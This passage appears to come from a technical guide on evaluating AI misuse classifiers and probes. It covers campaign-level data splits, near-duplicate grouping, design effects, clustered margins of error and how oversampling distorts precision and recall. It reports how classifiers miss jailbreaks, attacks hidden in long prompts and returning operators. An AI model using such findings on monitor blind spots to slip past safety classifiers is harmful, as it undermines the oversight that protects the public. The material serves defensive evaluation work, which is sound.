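The 8.4-point gap on Llama may also be partly an artefact. The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. This can lower a pooled AUC even if every probe ranks its own test prompts well. Holding out a dataset can also remove training data that any sensible developer would include. Without the Enron emails, most of the emails left in training contain attacks, which may be why the probe then flagged 17.4% of the harmless Enron emails.

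More importantly for a misuse audit, holding out a dataset is different from holding out a campaign. Mosscap draws on 224,000 attempts, presumably by many people, and holding it out removes all of them along with their shared task and system prompt. That is a much harsher test than holding out one operator. Conversely, two datasets may contain versions of the same public jailbreak, and then holding out either one is too lenient. *When Benchmarks Lie* states that its method understates the gap when datasets share a methodology, and that it doesn't test attackers who adapt to the classifier. The study shows that a random split can badly overstate accuracy on unfamiliar sources, but its figures shouldn't be used to estimate the loss on unfamiliar campaigns.

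### How Google DeepMind split its data

Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models, shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets. They took the ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and the traffic for validation and testing from another. The validation set used only prompts unrelated to coding, and the test set used only coding prompts. They chose the threshold on the validation set, so they could not tune it to the traffic on which they reported errors.

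They also kept derived prompts on the same side of the split as their originals. They tested known jailbreaks by applying a list of them to the harmful prompts already in the test set. If they had generated the jailbreak versions first and then split at random, the probe would have trained on rewordings of its test prompts. They built the long harmless prompts the same way, from coding queries in the test set.

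Some kinds of shift, including jailbreaks and very long prompts, appeared only in the test set. The table gives miss rates for four probes on ordinary short attacks and on attacks placed among whole code repositories.

| Probe | Long prompts in training? | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | No | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% |
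| The team's selected probe | No | 8.6% | 3.0% |

In a test with only short attacks, the four probes would have looked fairly similar, even though two of them miss nearly every attack in long prompts. The attention probe improved greatly when its training included long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe got most of the same benefit from a change in design, which the team could see only because it had kept long prompts out of that probe's training.

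The data is split by prompt and kind of traffic rather than by operator or date. Cybersecurity experts curated the short attacks on both sides of the split, and if the same few people supplied them, the probe may have partly learned which examples those people tend to choose. The 8.6% miss rate is therefore best read as the rate for new prompts similar to those in its training data.

### Building the groups

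To hold out campaigns, an evaluator has to work out which requests belong together. Normalised exact matching takes the least work. It removes differences in capital letters, spacing and invisible characters, then groups requests with identical text. It rarely links unrelated requests, but it misses requests that differ by even one word. *When Benchmarks Lie* found exact duplicates across datasets for 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, so exact matching across those datasets would not have linked any attacks.

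Those benign copies can also leak between training and test data. If a prompt appears in two datasets, holding out one leaves the other copy in training, so leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't always remove this leak, although the paper says it does. The probe may then perform better on the harmless test prompts than it would on new ones. An evaluator should group harmless requests as carefully as harmful ones, particularly when one customer's software sends thousands of requests built on the same text.

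Near-duplicate hashing catches small edits. It breaks each request into overlapping phrases of, say, five words, and measures the overlap between two requests as

*J* = (phrases in both) / (phrases in either)

Comparing every pair of requests would take too long in a large dataset, so the usual method, MinHash, computes short fingerprints of each request. Corresponding fingerprints of two requests match with probability *J*. A typical setup computes 100 fingerprints per request, in 20 blocks of five, and fully compares two requests only if all five fingerprints match in at least one block. The chance that a pair is fully compared is 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% when *J* is 0.8, 47% when it is 0.5, and 5% when it is 0.3.

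The method works well for a long template with a short slot. Two prompts that share 300 words and end in different 20-word requests have a *J* of about 0.88. If the shared template is only 50 words and each user adds 200 words of their own, *J* drops to about 0.10 and the method will almost certainly fail to link the prompts.

Template extraction handles that second case better. It finds fixed text that recurs across many requests and treats the rest as variable, so it can link prompts that share only one distinctive passage. Without a minimum length or a rarity check, polite openings and standard formatting instructions will link thousands of unrelated users.

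All of these methods miss paraphrases and translations. To catch those, an evaluator can use an embedding model, which turns each request into a list of numbers so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists, and then cluster the lists. However, the similarity cutoff for clustering is hard to choose. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the average text similarity was 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different ones. With averages that close, almost any cutoff will probably group many unrelated requests and separate many related ones. Embeddings also tend to group requests by subject, so ransomware requests from two unrelated people may end up in the same cluster.

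Comparing text can't link the requests in every campaign. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers' software divided its work into tasks such as scanning a network or checking a password, and Anthropic found that each task looked legitimate in isolation. These requests have little wording in common, so linking them requires account data, such as a shared payment method, device, network address or pattern of timing.

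Account data can also link unrelated requests. Anthropic describes one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It also found that some of the accounts serving Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies used the same proxy services. An activist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys, which mixed the attacker's requests with the legitimate owners' requests. In such cases, the evaluator needs to divide an account's traffic by session or content before linking it to anything else.

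In practice, evaluators combine several signals. A simple way is to link any two requests that match strongly on at least one signal, then treat all requests connected by a chain of links as one group. But if request A shares a template with B, and B shares a proxy with C, then A and C join the same group even if they have nothing in common. A few popular proxies could connect most of a dataset this way, leaving little to split. To prevent this, evaluators can read a sample from the largest groups and drop whichever type of link is joining unrelated requests.

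### Merging too little and too much

An invented example shows how the choice of groups changes the result. A dataset has 100 harmful requests from four campaigns. Campaigns A (40 requests) and B (30) seek ransomware, and campaigns C (20) and D (10) seek phishing emails. Assume that the classifier catches:

- 95% of requests if its training data include the same campaign
- 60% if they include only another campaign on the same subject
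- 20% if they include nothing on the subject

The evaluator holds out one group at a time, trains on the rest, and averages recall over all 100 requests.

| Grouping | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 95% |
| Too fine: A and B each broken into two groups | 84.5% |
| By campaign | 60% |
| Too coarse: by subject | 20% |

The second row could arise if A and B each switched language halfway through and the evaluator used only text matching. Each half then has its other half in training, so the classifier catches 95% of those 70 requests. It catches 60% of the 30 from C and D, which gives (66.5 + 18) / 100, or 84.5%. (This assumes that the classifier recognises a campaign across languages when the text matching does not.)

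Grouping by subject can instead make the estimate too low. When the evaluator holds out all the ransomware requests, the classifier is trained without any, though any real developer would have included some. The 20% is a fair estimate for an entirely new subject, but much too low for a new campaign on a familiar one. Grouping by subject also leaves only two groups to average over, and the precision of the estimate depends largely on the number of groups.

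*When Benchmarks Lie* found something similar when it held out entire categories of attack. For direct harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% with one dataset held out at a time and 44.6% with the whole category held out. That category contains only two datasets, and their activations in the model are similar, so training on one had made the other easier for the probe to classify. For jailbreaks and for attacks hidden in outside text, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by a percentage point or less. An evaluator who isn't sure how finely to group requests can run the test at two or three levels of grouping and report all the results. The choice of grouping hardly matters if the results are close.

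### Known and new campaigns, before and after the cut

Group splits and temporal splits address different leaks. An evaluator can combine them into four tests, each for a different question about deployment.

| | Requests from the training period | Requests from after the cut date |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaigns with examples in training** | Will the classifier find the rest of a known campaign in existing logs? | Will it catch known operators and templates when they return? |
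| **Campaigns without examples in training** | Would it have found other campaigns from the same period that nobody had labelled? | Will it catch new campaigns after deployment? |

One trained classifier is enough for all four. Before training, the evaluator sets aside some whole groups from the period before the cut, plus a random share of the requests from the remaining groups. After training, the evaluator sorts the later requests by whether their group appears in the training data. Later requests from the groups set aside are simplest to leave out, because their campaigns are old but absent from the training data.

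A temporal split without groups merges the two cells on the right, and its result depends on how many old campaigns continued past the cut. A group split without dates gives only the lower left cell, so it doesn't measure the effect of drift.

A reasonable objection to holding out every known campaign is that real attackers come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. A classifier trained on the earlier requests has an advantage against such an operator, so a test that removes those requests from training will understate how well it does.

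The formula from the temporal tests also applies here if ν is the share of harmful requests that come from new campaigns and recall replaces the miss rates. Suppose recall is 95% on known campaigns and 60% on new ones, as in the example above, and that ten campaigns are active after the cut. Two are known and send 90% of the harmful requests, and the other eight are new. Overall recall, the share of harmful requests the classifier stops, is 91.5%. If each campaign counts equally, average recall is 67%. An operator worried about a single biological attack should care more about the 67% than the 91.5%, and most about the 60% recall on new campaigns.

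Recall on known campaigns should be measured on later requests, because attackers who return have often changed something. For instance, the developers of the virology platform changed it to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. The prompts that still reached Claude may then have looked quite different from those in the training data, and a random split of the old requests would not show whether the classifier could still catch them.

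## How many independent attempts does a test set contain?

A test set of 1,000 independent harmful attempts is large enough to measure recall to within a percentage point or two. If the attempts come from only 40 campaigns, and the classifier tends to catch or miss a campaign as a whole, the test is closer to 40 observations than to 1,000, and the estimate is less precise. A group split keeps a campaign's other attempts out of the training data, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the attempts in the test set still resemble one another.

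Survey statisticians and medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago, for instance in trials that give a treatment to whole schools. Pupils at the same school have a lot in common, so 1,000 pupils from 40 schools provide less information than 1,000 pupils picked from the whole country. Their formulas also work for misuse tests, with campaigns in place of schools.

### The design effect

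The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts from the same campaign. If ρ is 0, knowing the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the other. If ρ is 1, the classifier catches either all of a campaign or none of it. Suppose recall is 95% and ρ is 0.5. When the classifier misses one attempt, it has a 52.5% chance of missing another from the same campaign, but only a 5% chance of missing one from a different campaign.

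To see how ρ affects a recall estimate, suppose we score each attempt 1 if the classifier catches it and 0 if it doesn't. Let *r* be recall, and let the test set have *n* attempts in campaigns of *m* attempts each.

1. The variance of one score is *r*(1 − *r*), so the *n* variances add up to *n* × *r*(1 − *r*).
2. The variance of a total also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of attempts. Each attempt has *m* − 1 partners in its own campaign, so there are *n*(*m* − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρ × *r*(1 − *r*). Pairs from different campaigns have zero covariance.
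3. Adding these up gives *n* × *r*(1 − *r*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] for the total number of catches.
4. Recall is that total divided by *n*, so its variance is the same expression divided by *n*²:

Var = [*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance for independent attempts. The second is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision.

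With 1,000 attempts in 40 campaigns of 25 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, and the effective sample size is about 77. At 95% recall, the 95% margin of error grows from ±1.4 to ±4.9 percentage points.

Collecting more attempts from the same campaigns would barely increase the effective sample size. Each campaign of 25 attempts is equivalent to about 1.9 independent attempts here, and a campaign of any size can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, which is 2. Doubling every campaign to 50 attempts raises the effective sample size from 77 to 78, while doubling the number of campaigns raises it to 154.

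The same limit applies to repeated verdicts on one request. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item in a dataset ten times. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, because a model that got an item wrong once usually got it wrong again. An auditor who runs a prompted classifier ten times on each request shouldn't count the results as ten independent tests.

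### How large ρ is likely to be

In trials that randomise whole groups of people, ρ is usually small. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, though they vary widely. Even small values matter when clusters are large. With campaigns of 25 attempts, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4.

Tests of language models can have much higher values. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for three question-answering benchmarks with and without allowing for groups of related questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors for each benchmark, with ρ calculated as if all groups in a benchmark were the same size.

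| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Effective sample size | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 1,030 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (each maths problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 710 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 2,900 | 0.1 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is worth about a third as many independent ones.

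Generating test items from templates can produce an even larger loss. For *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built 6,690 multiple-choice questions about machine maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. They estimate that the questions are worth about 130 independent ones, which implies a ρ of around 0.9. The best model scored 73.6%, with a margin of error of about ±1.1 points if all the questions were independent and ±7.6 if they are worth only 130. The top three models scored within one point of each other, and tests that accounted for questions sharing a rule found no significant difference between them.

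A misuse test set that fills a few dozen jailbreak templates with different harmful requests has much the same structure, so a high ρ would not be surprising. But these figures all come from question answering, and ρ for a misuse classifier will depend on how each operator behaves. An operator who resends one template gets nearly the same score every time, while one who rewords the request after each block gets more varied results. If everyone stopped after their first success, each campaign would contain exactly one miss, and outcomes within a campaign could be negatively correlated. Estimating ρ from the classifier's own results, at the threshold it will use, is safer than borrowing a value.

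### Campaigns of different sizes

The formula needs one change when campaigns differ in size. If campaign *c* has *m*ₒ attempts, with the subscript now standing for the campaign, *m* becomes

*m*\* = Σ*m*ₒ² / *n*

This is the average size of the campaign that a randomly chosen attempt belongs to. It is larger than the ordinary average because most attempts come from the bigger campaigns. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalent formula, 1 + [(CV² + 1)*m̄* − 1]ρ, where *m̄* is the ordinary average and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by that average.

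In clinical trials, the correction for uneven group sizes is often minor. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* cites work finding that, in one type of trial, uneven groups rarely reduce efficiency by more than 10%. Patient groups tend to be similar in size, whereas misuse campaigns range from a handful of requests to many millions.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 attempts has one campaign of 600 and 40 campaigns of 10. The classifier catches every attempt in the large campaign and in 30 of the small ones, and misses every attempt in the other ten. Attempts in the same campaign always have the same outcome, so ρ is 1. Using the average campaign size of 24.4 in the formula gives an effective sample size of 41, the number of campaigns. Using *m*\* instead, which is (600² + 40 × 10²) / 1,000 = 364, gives only about 2.7.

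That figure is right for recall by attempt, although it seems very low for a test with 41 campaigns. If the classifier had missed the one large campaign and performed the same on the other 40, recall would have been 30% instead of 90%.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average cluster size when sizes vary little, and the largest as a cautious alternative. Here the largest would give an effective sample size of 1.7, which is at least close.

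### Should every attempt count equally, or every campaign?

The same results give quite different recall figures depending on the weighting. The margins below use ρ = 1.

| Weighting | Recall | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt counts equally | 90% | about ±35 points |
| Every campaign counts equally | 75.6% (31 of 41) | ±13 points |
| Largest campaign left out | 75% (30 of 40) | ±13 points |

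The 90% figure estimates how much harmful traffic the classifier stops. This is the right figure when harm grows with the number of answers, as when an operator sends phishing messages in bulk or uses a model's answers for distillation. A practical advantage is that the estimate doesn't depend on how the evaluator grouped the attempts, though its margin of error does. However, it describes future traffic well only if the mix of large and small campaigns stays similar.

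The 75.6% estimates the chance of catching an attempt from a campaign picked at random. It better predicts how well the classifier will catch attempts by the next operator, whose campaign could be any size, so it suits areas such as biological weapons. But it depends heavily on how attempts are grouped into campaigns. If the evaluator mistakenly splits the large campaign into 60 campaigns of 10 attempts each, recall by campaign rises from 75.6% to 90%. Recall by campaign also gives a curious user's single request as much weight as a long operation by a state-backed group.

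Recalculating the per-attempt figure without the largest campaign is a quick way to check it, though the result doesn't estimate anything an operator needs to know. If the figure drops from 90% to 75%, that one campaign was responsible for the good result.

Some researchers choose weights to get the narrowest margin. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reports that Kerry and Bland compared equal weights, weights by size and minimum-variance weights, and found that minimum-variance weights needed the smallest sample. These give each campaign a weight proportional to *m*ₒ / [1 + (*m*ₒ − 1)ρ]. When ρ is 0.5, a campaign of 600 gets a weight of 2.00 and a campaign of 10 gets 1.82, so the result is close to counting campaigns equally. This works well if recall doesn't depend on campaign size. If large campaigns are easier to catch, the weighted figure lies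 somewhere between those from equal weights and weights by size, and is harder to interpret than either.

Recall and campaign size are probably related, because the classifier affects how long a campaign lasts. Suppose it has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, and each attacker rewords a request until one version gets through. The average attacker sends ten attempts. Recall is 90% averaged over attempts and about 74% averaged over campaigns, yet every attacker gets an answer. Another attacker might find a working template and use it thousands of times, which would lower recall by attempt. If one answer can do serious damage, an auditor should also report the share of campaigns that got nothing through.

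### Working out the margin from the results

An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to get a margin of error. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences that measures directly how far each cluster departs from the average. In Miller's version, the ordinary variance gains an extra term for every pair of items in the same cluster. Rearranged for recall, with *k*ₒ for the number of attempts caught in campaign *c* and *r̂* for overall recall, it is

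SE = (1/*n*) × √[ Σ (*k*ₒ − *r̂* × *m*ₒ)² ]

where the sum runs over campaigns. Take the 40 campaigns of 25 again, and suppose that the classifier misses 20 attempts in one campaign, 10 in each of three others and none in the remaining 36.

1. Compute recall over all attempts. Here it is 950 / 1,000, or 95%.
2. For each campaign, subtract the expected number of catches (0.95 × 25 = 23.75) from the actual number. The difference is 1.25 for the 36 campaigns with no misses, −8.75 for the three with 10 misses, and −18.75 for the one with 20.
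3. Square the differences and add them up: 36 × 1.25² + 3 × 8.75² + 18.75² = 637.5.
4. Take the square root and divide by 1,000. The standard error is 2.5 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±4.9.

The ordinary formula would give a standard error of 0.69 points. The squared ratio of the clustered standard error to this one is the design effect, 13.4, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.52. To count campaigns equally instead, the evaluator computes recall for each campaign and divides the standard deviation of those values by the square root of the number of campaigns to get the standard error.

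The same method can compare two classifiers on the same attempts. Suppose a new version catches 970 of the 1,000, a gain of 2 points. If all 20 extra catches come from the campaign that the old version mostly missed, the clustered margin on the gain is ±3.9 points, and the improvement could easily be luck. If the new version catches five more in each of the four troublesome campaigns, the margin is ±1.9 points. Miller advises evaluators to publish the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which would let readers see that the 1,000 attempts came from 40 campaigns.

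The *cluster bootstrap* estimates a margin of error by simulation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, implements it by resampling whole clusters rather than single items. For recall, it works as follows.

1. List the campaigns, with the number of attempts and catches in each. Say there are *K* of them.
2. Draw *K* campaigns at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
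3. Compute recall on the drawn campaigns, by attempt or by campaign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

Drawing single attempts instead of whole campaigns would break up the campaigns and give roughly the same narrow margin of error as the ordinary formula. The bootstrap is useful for figures whose margin of error has no simple formula, such as recall at a threshold that the evaluator recalculates for each draw.

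### Why both methods fail with few campaigns

Both methods use the test set to estimate how much campaigns differ, so they can be badly wrong if it contains only a few. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of campaigns entirely and catches every attempt in the rest. If the test set has five campaigns, there is a 33% chance that the classifier catches all five. The clustered standard error is then zero and every bootstrap draw gives 100%, so both methods give perfect recall with no uncertainty, although true recall is 80%. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier for small samples (2.78 for five campaigns) doesn't help, because the standard error is still zero.

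One dominant campaign causes a similar problem even when there are many small ones. In the example with a campaign of 600, the clustered margin is ±13 points because the classifier happened to catch that campaign. If it had missed the campaign, the margin would have been ±36. The bootstrap interval runs from roughly 65% to 97%, but about 36% of the draws leave out the large campaign and the rest include it at least once, so the results fall into two groups. None of the draws contains a large campaign that the classifier missed, because the test set had no such campaign.

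Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such methods on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. They drew 100 true scores and generated 200 datasets for each score at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, which made 80,000 datasets per experiment. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true score, which a 95% interval should do 95% of the time.

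Even with 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions and small datasets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage. The only method that did so at every size was a Bayesian model that allows for clusters. For misuse results, it would work like this:

1. Assume that each campaign has its own recall, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean θ. A second number, *d*, controls how much campaigns differ, and ρ = 1 / (1 + *d*).
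2. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from broad starting distributions. For θ, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
3. For each pair, compute the probability of getting exactly the observed number of catches in every campaign. The formula for this is the *beta-binomial* distribution, which is a binomial whose success rate varies from one campaign to the next.
4. Resample the θ values in proportion to those probabilities and take the middle 95%.

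The model starts from a range of possible recalls, so its interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the classifier catches everything. If the classifier catches all five of five campaigns, and ρ is fixed at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives a 95% probability that recall is above 61%. That range is wide because five campaigns are too few to justify a more precise estimate.

The simulations favored the Bayesian method somewhat because they generated data from the model it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also drew the true scores from other distributions, and the method's coverage was still close to correct, while the other methods did poorly on small datasets. But the scores of individual clusters always followed a beta distribution, and the clustering was strong, with ρ above 0.59 in half of the datasets. Clustered standard errors might do better when clustering is weaker.

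The parameter θ is the expected recall on a new campaign, so the model effectively weights by campaign. In the example with one campaign of 600, its estimate would be near 75%, and its interval would be the wrong one to report with a recall of 90%.

### When the classifier misses nothing

A classifier that catches every attempt in a test set may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a classifier has no misses in 1,000 independent attempts, its miss rate is probably below 0.3%.

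The same formula gives the test size needed to rule out a given miss rate. For a rate of 1%, *n* must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the test needs at least 299 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for harmful answers from a model, along with 2,995 trials for a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A smaller test can easily produce a perfect score by luck. For example, a classifier that misses 0.1% of attempts has a 59% chance of catching every attempt in a test of 520.

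All these numbers refer to independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial calculation over dividing by the design effect, which is only a first approximation here because it corrects a variance rather than the chance of seeing no misses. The two methods can give quite different results. The table assumes that a classifier caught all 1,000 attempts in 40 campaigns of 25 attempts each.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Campaigns of 25 needed to rule out 1% |
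|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 0.3% | 12 |
| ρ = 0.5, beta-binomial | 2.0% | 79 |
| ρ = 0.5, treated as 77 independent attempts | 3.8% | 156 |
| ρ = 1 | 7.2% | 299 |

The approximation understates the evidence in this case. With ρ at 0.5, a campaign that the classifier handles badly has 25 chances to produce a miss, so a campaign with no misses is stronger evidence than 1.9 independent attempts with no misses.

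If a test has no misses, an evaluator can't tell which row applies, because ρ can't be estimated when every outcome is the same. The evaluator could raise the threshold until the classifier misses some attempts, and then check whether the misses fall in the same campaigns. But this gives ρ at a different threshold, and the value may not carry over exactly. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count campaigns, so that ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 299 campaigns. Ruling out a 0.01% rate would take almost 30,000, far more than anyone is likely to collect in a rare category. Kaur argues that for very rare harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

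Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security firm, and such firms may benefit if developers decide they need more outside testing. The sample sizes come from standard arithmetic that anyone can check. The paper's conclusions about eight existing test suites are less certain, because they rely on assumed harm rates rather than measured ones. For example, it finds that most of the suites are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but nobody knows whether 1% is the right rate to worry about.

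### What counts as one trial

The number of trials also depends on how people ran the test. When a tester sends a fixed list of prompts, Kaur treats each prompt as a trial, subject to the correction for clustering. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous response, the whole session is one trial. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. Counting the hundred prompts separately would inflate the sample a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way evaluators would misuse these formulas.

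One such session can still be worth more than thousands of fixed prompts. In an example with invented rates, a red-teamer would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the red-teamer fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9), or 9. If the unsafe system fails on 0.1% of fixed prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the red-teamer also breaks safe systems 85% of the time, a failed attack lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. An evaluator can estimate the success rate on unsafe systems by trying the same procedure on a system known to be weak. The rate for safe systems is harder to establish because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe.

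Published results often don't make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 disclosure for its model Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever any of its five responses was harmful, that rate could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

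According to the disclosure, the problem also appeared in about half of the sampled responses in one of the four cases. This suggests clustering, because harmful responses were very rare overall. If the disclosure had included the count of harmful responses for each prompt, a reader could have estimated ρ and calculated both rates.

### False positives cluster too

Harmless requests from one customer's software can be as alike as the attempts in a campaign. For example, a company might use a language model to summarise reports about computer viruses. Each request would contain the same long instructions and many security terms, so the classifier would probably flag nearly all of them or nearly none.

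Suppose a test set has 50,000 harmless requests, 2,000 from this company and 48,000 from unconnected users. The classifier flags all of the company's requests and 24 of the others. The false-positive rate is 4.05% with the company and 0.05% without it. The margin around the 4.05% is ±0.17 points if we treat the requests as independent and ±7.5 points under the clustered formula. The clustered interval extends well below zero, so it can't be taken literally, but its width shows that the 4.05% depends almost entirely on one customer.

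News events can cause clusters of false positives across many customers, as when discussion of the Middle East set off Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Grouping by customer wouldn't catch these, so an evaluator should also check whether false positives cluster by date or subject.

The operator usually knows who its large customers are and whether they will still be sending requests next month. It can report their false-positive rates separately and calculate a margin of error only for the rest, where the customers in the test represent others outside it. It can also report the share of customers with more than, say, 1% of their requests wrongly flagged, since an overall rate of 0.05% could mean that all customers are occasionally affected or that the product doesn't work for a few.

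Clustered false positives can also distort the threshold. An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% on this test set can allow only 50 false positives, so the threshold has to rise until almost all of the company's 2,000 requests pass. Attacks with similar scores from any sender will then pass too. Giving the company its own threshold would avoid this loss of recall on other accounts, but an attacker with access to the company's account would face a weaker check.

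## What does oversampling rare harm categories do to the reported figures?

In the running example, 1,500 of ten million requests are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two. That is too few to measure recall, so evaluators build *enriched* test sets, in which harmful or rare items are more common than in real traffic. People use "oversampling" for three practices with different effects.

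| Practice | What it distorts | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling real harmful requests at a known, higher rate | Precision, accuracy, *F*₁ and the flag rate | Recall and the false-positive rate |
| Filling a category with synthetic, expert-written or already flagged requests | All of those, and recall too | The false-positive rate |
| Duplicating rare items for training | The classifier's scores, which come out too high | The test figures, if the developer split the data before copying |

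An evaluator who recorded the sampling rates can use them to weight the sampled requests back to their proportions in traffic. This doesn't work for a category of invented requests, because an invented request has no known probability of appearing in traffic.

Copying rare items before splitting the data causes the same leak as a shared template. If a developer makes ten copies of each rare item and then holds out a random 20%, almost every copy in the test set also appears in the training set, and 30 distinct requests look like 300. Sharma and colleagues guarded against a similar leak from reworded copies by testing on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only disguises absent from their training data. But all of those attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covers few distinct requests despite its many disguises.

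### Precision depends on how common harm is

Suppose *N* requests arrive and a share π of them is harmful. A classifier with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* flags *r*π*N* harmful requests and *f*(1 − π)*N* harmless ones, so

precision = *r*π / [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)]

The role of π is easier to see in the odds that a flagged request is harmful:

odds = (*r* / *f*) × π / (1 − π)

In the example, *r*/*f* is about 741. The odds of harm in traffic are 1 to 6,666, and multiplying by 741 gives 1 to 9, or 10% precision. On a balanced test set the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the same multiplication gives 741 to 1, or 99.9% precision, for the same classifier at the same threshold.

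| Prevalence in the test set | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% (traffic) | 10% | 99.905% | 99.985% |
| 1% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 99% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 90% |
| 50% (balanced) | 99.9% | 83.3% | 50% |

Enrichment raises precision here but lowers accuracy, because the classifier is much better on harmless requests than on harmful ones. It also changes whether the classifier looks better than one that flags nothing. Each true positive adds one correct decision and each false positive removes one, so a classifier is more accurate than flagging nothing only if its precision is above 50%. In traffic, this classifier adds 1,000 correct decisions and removes 9,000. Its *F*₁ rises from 0.17 in traffic to 0.80 on the balanced set, and Pendlebury and colleagues insisted on a realistic class ratio because of this kind of increase.

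Scores from the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) show how large the effect can be. The benchmark uses prompts that language models wrote to break specific safety rules, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. On the cybersecurity prompts, Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an *F*₁ of 83.5% and a recall of 75.9%. If the two classes are the same size, that implies a precision of about 93% and a false-positive rate of about 6%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 0.2% at a prevalence of 0.015%. This conversion is rough because the published scores may be averages over subcategories. The false-positive rate would probably also be lower on ordinary requests, which are easier to tell from attacks than the benchmark's harmless prompts are.

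A balanced test set can also lead a developer to choose a bad threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall in the example from 66.7% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.09% to 2%. Accuracy on the balanced set would rise from 83.3% to 96.5%, but in traffic the classifier would flag about 201,000 requests instead of 10,000 and catch only 425 more harmful ones.

### Recall needs representative positives

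Recall doesn't contain π, so many evaluators treat it as safe from enrichment. That is true only if the harmful items in the test set, the *positives*, are a random sample of real harmful requests. Suppose harmful requests come in several types, with type *c* making up a share *p*꜀ of real ones and *q*꜀ of the test set. If recall on that type is *r*꜀, then

measured recall − true recall = Σ (*q*꜀ − *p*꜀) × *r*꜀

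The difference is zero if the test set's mix of harm types matches real traffic or if the classifier performs equally well on every type. Neither condition is likely when someone has written the positive examples to fill a quota.

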